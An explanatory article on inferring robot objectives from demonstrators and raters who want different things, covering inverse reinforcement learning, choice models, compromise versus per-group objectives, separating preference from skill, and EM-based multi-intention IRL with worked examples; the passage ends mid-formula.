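# Learning robot objectives from demonstrators and raters who want different things

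## The problem and three possible answers

People can teach robots tasks that are hard to program by hand. Demonstrators show the robot what to do by guiding its arm, steering it remotely or doing the task themselves while it observes. Raters compare, rank or label examples of the robot's behaviour. From these data the robot infers an objective, which is a rule for scoring its behaviour, and then looks for behaviour that scores well. Driving is a standard example. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) points out that it is difficult to write down exactly how a driver should trade off competing goals, and easier to watch someone drive.

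Most methods for learning a robot's objective from people are built for a single teacher, or for many teachers who want the same thing. Real data often come from people who want different things. One person wants the robot to hurry, another wants it to keep its distance, and a robot that has learned from both still has to choose how to move.

### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee past a seated person. This example is invented, but it closely resembles one in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), where a robot arm brings a coffee mug down from a cabinet to a table while someone sits nearby.

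A **state** is a description of the world at one moment, detailed enough to predict what happens after the robot acts. For the cup, it would include the position and speed of the arm and where the person sits. An **action** is what the robot does in that state, such as sending a command to its motors. A **trajectory** is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task. A **policy** is a rule that tells the robot what to do in each state. A **reward function** scores states and actions and represents what a person wants. The reward of a trajectory is usually the sum of the scores along it.

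The most common simple form of reward function is linear:

r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, φ is a list of measurable features, and θ is a list of weights, one per feature. The dot means to multiply each feature by its weight and add the results. For Losey and colleagues' coffee mug, the features might be how upright the mug is and how near it is to the table. The robot can measure φ, but only the person knows θ.

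This split matters a good deal for what follows, because two people can agree on every feature of a trajectory and still disagree about which trajectory is better. Suppose the cup robot has three routes. Route A is fast and passes close to the person, route B is slow and distant, and route C lies in between. Score each route from 0 to 1 on speed and on distance. A gets 1 for speed and 0 for distance, B gets 0 and 1, and C gets 0.7 on both. Group 1, which is 60% of users, puts all its weight on speed. Group 2, the other 40%, puts all its weight on distance. The linear formula then gives these values:

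| Route | Group 1 (60% of users) | Group 2 (40% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| A: fast and close | 1 | 0 |
| B: slow and distant | 0 | 1 |
| C: in between | 0.7 | 0.7 |

For convenience, the table puts both groups on the same scale, so that 0.7 for one person counts as much as 0.7 for another. Demonstrations don't guarantee that this assumption holds.

### From behaviour to an objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argued in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than directly copied behaviour does. For example, if the person moves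 their chair, the robot can still apply "keep your distance", but a recorded path is of little use.

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is hard for two reasons. First, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any behaviour optimal. Ramachandran and Amir give a less trivial example, a four-state problem in which three quite different reward functions explain the same policy. They therefore keep a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. Second, people make mistakes. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, lists the usual causes: robots are difficult to steer remotely, robot arms have many joints, and human attention is limited.

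So the robot needs a model of how people choose, one that allows for error. The standard model makes better options exponentially more likely. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived it for whole trajectories. With the parameter β that later authors usually include, it reads:

P(ξ | θ) = exp(β θ·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β θ·Φ(ξ′))

Here, ξ is the trajectory the person showed, and Φ(ξ) is the sum of its features over all steps. The sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory ξ′ the person could have shown. IRL searches for the weights θ that make the observed demonstrations most probable. Bayesian IRL instead computes the probability of each θ given the demonstrations.

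The parameter β sets how reliably people pick what is best for them. If a person chooses between two trajectories whose rewards differ by 1, they choose the better one half the time when β = 0, which is random choice, about 73% of the time when β = 1, and more than 99% of the time when β = 5. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing a suboptimal trajectory approaches zero, and each demonstration becomes a strict constraint that nothing else the person could have done has a higher reward. Ramachandran and Amir describe their version of the parameter as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the same rule from a person who is content with a nearly optimal result; the more slack that person accepts, the lower β is. Since β multiplies the reward, doubling every weight and halving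 β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so this kind of behaviour cannot determine both β and the scale of the weights.

Another version of the rule works one action at a time:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s,a′))

Q\*(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over the actions a′ available in that state. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) calls this rule, known as Boltzmann rationality, one of the most common models in IRL. The two versions can give different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues show this with three equally good paths between two points, two of which share their first stretch. The trajectory version gives each path a third of the probability. The action version splits the probability at the first fork, so the separate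 path gets 50% and the others 25% each. A learner that uses the action version could therefore mistake the layout of the roads for a preference.

Ratings need very little extra machinery. When a rater sees two trajectories and picks one, the set of options shrinks to two, and the same rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂) = exp(β r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β r(ξ₁)) + exp(β r(ξ₂))]

Jeon and colleagues treat both demonstrations and comparisons as roughly rational choices from a set of options. They also show that what a choice reveals depends heavily on the set. In a small grid world with a rug, a comparison between two paths that both reach the goal can reveal that the person wants the rug left alone, but it carries no information about the goal. A demonstration gives information about the goal because the person could have gone somewhere else. But a rater does not have to be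 able to operate the robot, which is a main reason Bıyık prefers comparisons.

A single verdict also doesn't show the rater's reasons. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that an "overall" label forces raters to combine speed, smoothness, damage and other criteria into one answer. In its method, raters name each criterion in words and judge it separately. Both groups in the cup example would agree that route A is faster and that route B keeps further away, but they would disagree about which route is better.

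### What pooling assumes

The simplest way to use data from many people is to put them all in one pile. The probability of the pile is then a product with one factor per demonstration:

P(all demonstrations | θ) = P(ξ₁ | θ) × P(ξ₂ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

Every factor uses the same θ, regardless of who gave the demonstration. Pooling therefore assumes that all contributors share one objective, and it can explain disagreement only as the randomness that β allows. Giving each person their own β does not change this. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) describes much of the earlier work on multiple experts as assuming that they share a reward function and perhaps differ in reliability. Under that assumption, someone with unusual wishes is hard to tell from someone who is bad at the task.

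The damage from pooling raters who disagree is clearest in comparisons. Suppose half the raters always prefer one trajectory and half always prefer the other. A Bradley-Terry model fit to their pooled answers gives each trajectory a 50% chance of being preferred, which means equal rewards. The fit would be the same if none of the raters had a preference.

How much harm this does depends on how much people differ. Ziebart and colleagues pooled GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks, and fitted a "collective utility function" to them. On trips kept back for testing, the model's predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. That makes it a useful predictor, perhaps good enough for recommending routes. But the remaining fifth reflects a mix of individual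 preferences, noise and road features missing from the model, and a single set of weights cannot separate them.

Other groups agree less. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, cite a study in which commercial airline pilots varied so much, even when following a flight plan fixed in advance, that it was more practical to learn from one trajectory and ignore the rest. Bıyık gives the example of a robot putting away a banana. The fruit shelf is full, the shelf above has some space but usually holds cooked meals, and the shelf below is nearly empty but is for toys. People will reasonably choose different shelves, so a single reward function fitted to all their answers is likely to fail. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes the same problem in crowdsourced ratings, where one annotator prefers the first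 of two trajectories, another prefers the second, and a third rates them equal. A single reward model trained on such labels may average incompatible criteria.

### Compromise, family or deferring

One answer is a **compromise objective**, a single reward function for everyone. In the cup example, the robot could always take route C, and every user would get 0.7. The robot needs no information about the user, and the maker has only one behaviour to test. A deliberately chosen compromise differs from the output of a pooled fit, which is the θ that best explains the combined data. A middle course is also not always acceptable. Bıyık discusses a car turning left across traffic while a truck hides an oncoming vehicle. An aggressive driver completes the turn before the other car arrives, and a timid one brakes hard when it appears. Both avoid an accident, but doing something in between may cause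 one. Route C is a decent compromise only because the example assigns it 0.7 for both groups.

The second answer is a **family of objectives**, a set of reward functions that each represent one user or a group of similar users. If the robot takes route A for Group 1 and route B for Group 2, everyone gets a reward of 1. So by knowing whom it serves, the robot can gain at most 0.3 per person over C.

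Achieving that gain takes data. When each piece of feedback is labelled with the person who gave it, the learning problem can be manageable. *LEMUR* (2026) trained a simulated running robot on the preferences of two simulated teachers, with a separate reward model for each. The teachers' weights on two goals ranged from a mild conflict, 0.6 and 0.4 against 0.4 and 0.6, to a sharp one, 0.9 and 0.1 against 0.1 and 0.9. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is training on the true rewards, the method scored above 0.9 for both teachers at every level of conflict. Real people give fewer and noisier answers. When demonstrations aren't labelled by objective, an algorithm also has to sort them, often by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing which demonstrations belong together and refitting each group's reward.

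Families also cost money to deploy. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider the choice from the point of view of the company that ships the robot. One shared policy costs little to check but often neglects minorities. With one policy per user, each policy relies on sparse, noisy feedback, and somebody has to validate every one. Their example is powered leg exoskeletons for medical use, for which US regulators require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. They propose a small number of group policies, with the deployer choosing how many.

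The third answer is **deferring**: the robot asks, waits or hands over control instead of acting on an objective it has inferred. The cup robot could stop and ask which route the person wants. Questions take the person's time, so much of the research is about asking fewer, better ones. Bıyık has the robot choose the comparison it expects to learn most from. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) first checks which features the earlier teaching left underspecified, then uses the result to choose its questions.

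Handing over control is an older idea in robotics. Some controllers make the arm go limp when a person pushes it, so that the person can move it freely. Losey and colleagues observe that such a robot returns to its original plan once the person lets go, and the person has to push again. They treat the push as evidence about θ, and in their user study with a real arm, participants preferred the robot that learned from being pushed. Jeon and colleagues likewise treat pressing the off switch as evidence that the person prefers a stopped robot to whatever it was about to do. Deferring is therefore an alternative to the other two answers, but it can also provide data for them.

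### Who is affected, and when

How the disagreement arises determines which answer the robot can use. "Users want different things" can describe three situations, and each needs different treatment.

**Different users at different times.** The robot brings coffee to one person in the morning and to another in the afternoon. Each trip affects one user, so the robot can do A for some users and B for others. It only needs to find out which user wants which. The comparison between 1 and 0.7 applies to this situation.

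**Several people affected at once.** The robot carries the cup past a table where a member of each group is sitting, and it can take only one route. If it knew both reward functions exactly, it could work out how much each person loses, but none of the routes listed gives both of them a reward of 1. Asking them won't settle it, since they will give different answers. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh one user against another, however much data the robot has about each.

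**One person's wishes can change.** Babeş-Vroman and colleagues mention a driver who wants to get to the store safely one day and is rushing to a meeting on another. Losey and colleagues likewise expect objectives to change from task to task and even from day to day. Labeling the data by person is then not enough, because the same person has several objectives. Such changes are also a problem for the basic inference. Ramachandran and Amir's model, for example, requires that the expert's policy stay the same over time.

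Bıyık tries to capture such changes with chains of comparisons in a driving task. Each new pair of clips continues from the end of the clip the person just chose, so being cut off in one clip can affect the choice in the next. The model has a separate set of weights for each of two moods and a probability of switching between them. In the user study, the two sets of weights did not differ significantly for individual users. Differences between users were much easier to see. Users varied widely in how much they cared about staying in the centre of the lane and away from the edge of the road, but their weights for speed and for avoiding collisions were very similar. These results don't establish that people's wishes are stable, since a hurry that lasts all morning may not show up in a string of short clips.

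## Checking whether people want different things or differ in skill

Bıyık fitted different weights to different users of the driving task, but this doesn't prove that the users wanted different things. People also differ in ability and habit, and every recording is affected by quirks of the controls and occasional accidental movements. In *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024) list preferences, noise, expertise and ways of solving the problem among the sources of variety in human demonstrations.

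### One path, five explanations

Suppose someone guides the cup robot in a wide arc around the seated person. They may want the robot to keep its distance, or they may have aimed for a shorter path and overshot, as beginners do. They may move everything in arcs, including their own arm. The joystick may move the robot's arm along only one axis at a time, or the person's hand may have slipped.

The recording is the same in all five cases, but later recordings would probably differ. Practice would straighten the beginner's path, a better joystick would help the person who was struggling with the controls, and the slip would not recur. The person who wants distance and the person with the habit would both keep making the arc, though the person with the habit may not care whether the robot copies it.

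In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) asked people to keep a cup close to a table while guiding a robot arm. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best demonstration would drop straight to the tabletop and stay there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is a more natural movement and something like a habit. The robot's model treated the difference from the best demonstration as noise.

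A robot that mistakes a demonstrator's clumsiness for a preference learns to be clumsy, and if it is learning a family of objectives, it may add one that nobody wants. The opposite mistake leads it to discard something that some users care about. *PrefMoE* provides some evidence on this second mistake. It tested RIME, an earlier noise filter that leaves out answers its reward models consider very unlikely. On six simulated locomotion tasks, the average score was 67.3 with the filter and 60.7 for a similarly simple reward model without it. On five manipulation tasks, average success was 62.5% with the filter and 62.7% without it, and the filter did worse on three of the five. *PrefMoE* attributes the manipulation results to the filter discarding answers about pairs that really were close calls. This is plausible, though the scores alone don't show which answers the filter should have kept.

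### Asking the same question twice

Random error is the easiest of the five causes to detect. Suppose that 60% of answers to one question favour route A over route B. Perhaps everyone wavers, and each person picks A with probability 0.6 whenever someone asks. Or perhaps the group is split, with 60% of people always picking A and 40% always picking B. With one anonymous answer per person, the two populations look identical. If 100 people answer twice, the expected counts are very different:

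| Two answers from the same person | Everyone wavers | The group is split |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 36 | 60 |
| B both times | 16 | 40 |
| One of each | 48 | 0 |

A wavering person repeats their first answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while someone in the split group always repeats it. Ten people can be enough to rule out pure wavering, because the chance that ten wavering people would all repeat their first answers is about 1 in 700.

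Real groups usually fall somewhere in between. Let p be one person's probability of choosing A, and let p vary from person to person. If a person's two answers are independent given their p, then:

P(one person answers the same way twice) − P(two different people agree) = 2 × Var(p)

Var(p) is the variance of p across people. It is zero if p is the same for everyone, in which case people repeat their own answers no more often than they match other people's. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and everyone answers according to their preference 90% of the time. A person then repeats an answer 82% of the time, while two different people agree only about 51% of the time. Most of the disagreement here comes from people having different preferences, even though everyone sometimes answers against their own.

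When a pair of clips is repeated, the second showing should come well after the first, because people remember recent answers. The clips should also swap sides, or someone who always clicks the one on the left will look perfectly consistent. A person who wavers may be careless or may see little difference between the routes. In the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.6 fixes only the product of β and the difference in reward, at about 0.41. A few pairs with an obvious answer, such as one with a clip in which the robot spills the coffee, help to separate carelessness from indifference.

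Consistent answers also don't prove that a rater wants what the answers suggest. A rater who misjudges distances because of the camera angle will make the same mistake each time. The test rules out random error, but ruling out other explanations requires other evidence. It still takes little effort, though it is easy to leave out. *PrefMoE* names inconsistency within a rater as one of its two central problems, but its experiments vary the number of raters and flip answers artificially instead of measuring how often raters give the same answer to a repeated question.

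Demonstrations need a slightly different test, since nobody guides a robot along exactly the same path twice. Each person can give several demonstrations from the same starting point, and the test can compare a feature of the paths, such as how close the cup came to the seated person.

### What unequal operators do to a policy

Much of the work on mixed demonstrations starts from differences in skill. A standard dataset is robomimic, from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Six people remotely controlled simulated robot arms. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. For comparison, a single experienced operator gave 200.

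The simplest method they tested was behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the current state. A variant with memory also uses the recent past. These are the success rates on a task in which the robot puts a square nut on a rod:

| Training data | Cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 200 demonstrations, one experienced operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |
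| 300 demonstrations, all six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| 100 demonstrations, the two experienced operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 demonstrations, the two adequate operators | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 demonstrations, the two inexperienced operators | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 200 demonstrations, experienced and inexperienced operators together | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Training on the 300 mixed demonstrations gave worse results than training on 200 from one good operator. Adding the inexperienced operators' data to the experienced pair's lowered the success rate of plain cloning by 12 percentage points but raised that of the variant with memory by about 7. Discarding demonstrations from everyone below some standard would therefore have hurt the variant with memory, which was the better learner. On the easiest task, lifting a cube, both methods succeeded every time with either dataset. These rates are for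 2021 methods and don't show what current robot policies can do.

The differences in the table may not come from skill alone. Mandlekar and colleagues say that the drop from one operator to six most likely comes from a mixture of poor demonstrations and different ways of doing the task. Their groups differ in experience, but operators may also have used different strategies, both within and across groups. The less skilled groups took longer, which could reflect fumbling or caution, and the score counts only whether the nut ends up on the rod. The experiment was not designed to find out whether the operators wanted different things.

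Jia and colleagues built simulated tasks with several valid solutions and collected roughly equal numbers of demonstrations of each, which makes this kind of variety easier to identify. In one task, the robot can get past six obstacles in 24 ways, and the dataset has four demonstrations of each. In another, the robot pushes two blocks into two target zones. The researchers built in the choice of which block goes where, but much of the variation in demonstration length comes from the demonstrators' different levels of experience. Because the researchers balanced the solutions themselves, the data show that people can do a task in different ways, but not which way anyone prefers.

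### Estimating expertise

If everyone is trying to do the same thing, a learner can estimate how good each person is and rely more on the better ones. *VILD* (2019) learned a reward function and each demonstrator's expertise together. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, did the same for a policy. Their method needs to know who gave each demonstration, but not how skilled that person is. When there are n possible actions, it assumes:

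P(person i takes action a in state s) = ρᵢ π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ) / n

Here π\* is the best policy, which the method assumes is the same for everyone, and ρᵢ is person i's expertise. At ρᵢ = 1 the person follows π\*, and at ρᵢ = 0 they act at random. The method fits π\* and each ρᵢ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. In a fuller version, expertise depends on the state, so one person can be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming.

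Robomimic's nut task has continuous actions, so it needs a variant of this formula. Averaged over seven mixtures of operators, the method succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for cloning with memory. With all 300 demonstrations, both succeeded 78.0% of the time. A test on chess endgames gives better evidence of whether ρ measures skill, because chess players have ratings. Beliaev and colleagues divided the players into five rating bands, and the estimated expertise rose with every band, from 0.921 to 0.933. But nearly all chess players want to win, so this test doesn't show how ρ behaves when people want different things.

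Users of the cup robot do not share a goal in that way. If the route counts as a single action and routes A, B and C are available, then n = 3. If Group 1 always takes route A and Group 2 always takes route B, the best fit of the formula makes A the optimal route, with expertise close to 1 for Group 1 and close to 0 for Group 2. The robot learns to serve 60% of its users and classes the other 40% as novices who choose at random. Repeated demonstrations would expose the mistake, because Group 2 always takes the same route, while people choosing at random among three routes would repeat their previous choice only a third of the time.

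Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, whose conference version appeared in 2025, allow for more than random error. Each person gets their own β and their own reward function:

rᵢ(s,a) = (θ + εᵢ)·φ(s,a)

They call θ the true reward and εᵢ person i's error in estimating it, but mathematically εᵢ could equally represent a difference in what person i wants. Adding any vector to θ and subtracting it from every εᵢ leaves all the predictions unchanged, because behaviour depends on the sum θ + εᵢ. The data therefore cannot determine how much of that sum is shared truth and how much is personal. For the cup robot, θ could put all its weight on speed, which makes Group 2 biased, or all its weight on distance, which makes Group 1 biased. The model is useful if there is some outside reason to believe in a single correct objective.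 Without such a reason, calling εᵢ a bias is the modeller's decision.

### Can behaviour settle it at all?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the problem does not depend on any particular model. They describe a person by a reward function and a **planner**, which is whatever turns that reward function into behaviour, including any biases. The robot sees only the behaviour. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

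Someone who always takes the slow, distant route B may want distance and plan well. They may instead want to come as close as possible but plan so badly that they always do the opposite. Or they may want nothing and take route B regardless. Watching more trips doesn't help, because the ambiguity remains even if the robot knows the person's policy perfectly, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. The ambiguity in ordinary IRL is milder. If the person acts optimally, watching them in enough different environments can identify the reward function, up to changes that make no practical difference.

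Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not resolve the ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Describing a person who wants nothing and follows a fixed policy takes scarcely more code than describing the policy alone. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so preferring the shorter description does not distinguish a sensible account from its exact opposite. They further argue that any sensible account of human biases is much longer than these silly ones. This last claim is a conjecture supported by examples, and the whole result depends on using a reasonable programming language.

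An assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour can help separate differences in what people want from differences in skill. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few minimal assumptions, plus enough data, will be enough. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions. A modest assumption for a robot might be that people rarely do the opposite of what they want. Another might be that a person's wishes stay fairly stable over an afternoon's practice or a change of controller, while their errors shrink. Under that second assumption, giving someone a new joystick tests whether their behaviour reflects their skill or their wishes.

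People's answers about what they want are also evidence, but interpreting them requires assumptions too. A spoken answer is a form of behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's views of their own values can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions. The theorem leaves it possible to separate wishes from mistakes, but only with an assumption, and users of any method that claims to do so should know what it assumes.

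### When none of the robot's objectives fits

The robot may also lack the feature that a person cares about. If the cup robot measures only speed and height above the table, someone who steers it around a laptop will look confused. Bobu and colleagues use β to detect this. Most methods fix β in advance, but theirs estimates it together with the weights. Since doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β, they hold the length of the weight vector at 1. The estimated β is then high if some set of weights explains the input well, and low if none does. When it is low, the robot can stop and ask, ignore the input, or fall back on what it believed before.

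The researchers tested this with 12 people, who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot measured efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked for paths that avoided the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot did not measure, its confidence was low for all weights.

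The researchers then moved the person but kept the start and end of the task the same. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also happened to avoid the laptop, and from those paths the robot inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. A robot can therefore fail to detect that its model is missing a feature when that feature is correlated with one the model includes. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, because the other paths ignored the laptop.

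For physical corrections, the robot compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. A much larger push suggests that the person wanted something else. In a further study with 12 people, this check brought the robot significantly closer to the desired motion when it didn't know the relevant feature, and made no significant difference when it did. The researchers knew which corrections the robot should be able to explain because they had told the participants what to aim for, but nobody would provide that information in a home.

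A low β still has several possible causes. Unsteady hands produce one, and so does pooling people who want different things. Fitting each person separately helps to tell these apart:

| Result of separate fits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Similar weights, different β | People differ in skill or care |
| Different weights, high β | People differ in wishes or stable habits |
| Low β for almost everyone | A feature is missing, or the controls are hard to use |
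| Low β for one person | That person is struggling, or cares about something the robot does not measure |

### An order of checks

Every demonstration and answer should be stored with a code for the person who gave it, the session, the controller used and how much practice the person had had. Recording these details takes almost no effort during collection, but they are often impossible to reconstruct afterwards. The repeated-answer test and expertise estimation both require them.

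Some questions and starting positions should come up again later in the session, and some on another day, with the clips on swapped sides. If the robot has two controllers, part of the group can switch between them. A difference that disappears after the switch probably came from the interface.

Comparing variation within and between people helps show whether they differ consistently. If one person's responses vary about as much as responses from different people, the data give little reason to build a family of objectives, though detecting rare or small differences may take a larger sample. If people agree with themselves much more than with each other, they differ in some stable way, and the separate fits can suggest whether that difference is in the weights or in β.

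**Asking for reasons** comes last because it takes the most time and because the earlier checks show which people and items to ask about. A person whose demonstrations fit none of the robot's objectives can say what they were trying to do. If they mention the laptop, the designers can add distance from the laptop as a feature and fit the data again. If β then rises on held-out demonstrations, what looked like noise was probably a preference about the laptop.

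## Sorting demonstrations by the objective behind them

A code stored with each demonstration identifies the demonstrator but not what that person wanted. If demonstrators also labelled every trip with its aim, the robot could solve one ordinary IRL problem per label. They rarely do, and without labels, grouping the demonstrations by aim requires knowing the rewards, which can't be inferred until the demonstrations are grouped. Multi-intention IRL infers both the groups and the rewards from unlabelled demonstrations. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did this with EM in 2011, and much of the later work improves on their method or is designed to avoid its weaknesses.

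### Alternating between groups and rewards

The model assumes K objectives, each with its own weights θₖ. Group k accounts for a share qₖ of the demonstrations, and the shares add up to 1. A demonstrator in group k picks each action by the Boltzmann rule, so the probability of a whole demonstration is a product over its steps:

P(ξᵢ | θₖ) = πₖ(a₁ | s₁) × πₖ(a₂ | s₂) × …

Here πₖ is the Boltzmann policy for the weights θₖ. The formula leaves out how the world responds to each action, because that is the same for every group and would cancel later.

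Since nobody knows which group a demonstration came from, its overall probability is an average over the groups:

P(ξᵢ) = q₁ P(ξᵢ | θ₁) + … + q_K P(ξᵢ | θ_K)

The probability of all the data is the product of these terms. With K = 1 it reduces to the pooled product. With more groups it is awkward to maximise directly, because the logarithm of each term is the logarithm of a sum, so the groups' weights cannot be fitted separately. If the labels were known, the logarithm would split into a separate piece for each group, which would remove this difficulty.

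EM gets the same convenient split by replacing each unknown label with a probability. Given some current guess at the shares and weights, Bayes' rule yields the **membership** of demonstration i in group k:

zᵢₖ = qₖ P(ξᵢ | θₖ) / [q₁ P(ξᵢ | θ₁) + … + q_K P(ξᵢ | θ_K)]

Averaging the known-label formula over these memberships gives the quantity to maximise:

Σᵢ Σₖ zᵢₖ log qₖ + Σᵢ Σₖ zᵢₖ log P(ξᵢ | θₖ)

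The shares appear only on the left of the plus sign and the weights only on the right, so the method can update them separately. The best share for a group is its average membership, qₖ = Σᵢ zᵢₖ / N, where N is the number of demonstrations. The best weights θₖ come from ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL, except that demonstration i counts zᵢₖ times instead of once. The method then uses the new shares and weights to compute new memberships, and repeats the cycle. As long as each refit improves on the old weights, no round makes the data less probable.

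### One round with numbers

Suppose the cup robot passes five seated people on every trip, and the demonstrator steers it either close to or wide of each person. Let dₖ be the extra reward that group k gets from a close pass. With β = 1, a demonstrator in group k passes close with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−dₖ)).

Start with equal shares and a rough guess: d₁ = 0.69 and d₂ = −0.69. Group 1 then passes close two-thirds of the time and Group 2 one-third. A trip with four close passes and one wide pass has probability (2/3)⁴ × (1/3) = 0.066 under Group 1 and (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) = 0.008 under Group 2. Its membership in Group 1 is therefore 0.066 / (0.066 + 0.008), or about 0.89. Four trips give these results:

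| Trip | Close passes | Wide passes | Membership in Group 1, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The first-round memberships in Group 1 add up to 2.64, so its share rises from 0.5 to 0.66. The refit counts 97% of trip 1 toward Group 1, 89% of trip 2, and so on, for a total of about 10.5 close passes out of 13.2. That is 80%, which corresponds to d₁ = 1.37. Group 2 ends up with 36% close passes and d₂ = −0.56. In the second-round memberships, which use these new values, three of the trips are more firmly sorted, but trip 3 is as ambiguous as before.

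Each refit in this example only requires calculating a percentage, but in a real task it requires solving a complete IRL problem for every group in every round.

Knowing who demonstrated each trip can help sort the ambiguous ones. If trips 3 and 4 came from the same person, and that person wanted the same thing both times, their probabilities multiply. In the first round, the pair would have a membership of 0.20 in Group 1, so trip 3 would move to Group 2.

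### Puddles and a highway

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried the method on a five-by-five grid with puddles between the start and the goal. They used 12 trajectories, five from an imagined expert who avoids the puddles and seven from one who ignores them. They allowed five groups and ran ten rounds of EM, which produced two distinct policies and three copies. They matched the groups to the two experts by hand. The clear trajectories went to the right expert. Either expert might have taken one ambiguous path, and its membership in the puddle-avoiding group after the first round was a reasonable 0.3.

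The other test used a simulated highway with three lanes, an off-road strip on each side and traffic. A human subject drove in four styles. In "Safe", the driver avoided both collisions and the off-road strips, while in "Student" the driver avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road. In "Demolition", the driver hit every car but stayed on the road, and in "Nasty" the driver hit every car and didn't mind leaving it. The reward features were speed, collisions and off-road visits, and the researchers allowed six groups.

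The learner then received a new piece of Student driving, used it to estimate the probability of each group, and acted on a merged reward weighted by those probabilities. This earned more reward than pooling all the earlier driving with the new piece, which supports separating the styles. It also earned more than learning from the new piece alone, which shows that old data from other drivers can still help.

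But the published comparison covers only the Student style, and one person acted out all four styles. Avoiding every car and hitting every car are also much easier to tell apart than the preferences of two people who want their coffee brought at slightly different distances.

### How many groups?

EM needs K, the number of groups, in advance. The likelihood of the training data can't be used to choose K, because an extra group can always duplicate an existing one, so adding a group never makes the best fit worse.

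Allowing too many groups and ignoring the copies, as the puddle grid suggests, doesn't always work. In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) varied the true number of reward functions from one to six in a larger grid world, with 16 short demonstrations for each. Fixing K at two or five made imitation worse when K was above or below the true number. If K is too low, one reward has to cover incompatible behaviour, and a likely reason that too high a K also hurts is that each group has too little data.

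A penalty for complexity is a simple alternative. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, picks the K with the lowest value of

BIC = −2 log L + p log N

where L is the likelihood of the data, p the number of fitted parameters and N the number of demonstrations. For a reward with 24 features, each extra group adds 24 weights and one share. With 1,000 demonstrations, the group therefore has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 25 × log(1,000) / 2, or about 86, to be worth including. Cross-validation is another option: fit the model for several values of K and keep the one that best predicts demonstrations left out of the fit.

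A **Dirichlet process** instead sets no upper limit on the number of groups and adds them as needed to fit the data. Choi and Kim used one for multi-intention IRL in 2012, with rewards linear in the features. Bighashdel and colleagues extended the idea to neural-network rewards, in which all groups share the early layers and each has its own final layer.

Both methods rely on the Chinese restaurant rule, named after an imaginary restaurant where newcomers tend to join the busier tables. The algorithm takes one demonstration out and asks which group it should join, given where the others are. If M is the total number of demonstrations and Mₖ the number of others in group k, then before looking at the behaviour:

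P(join group k) = Mₖ / (M − 1 + α)

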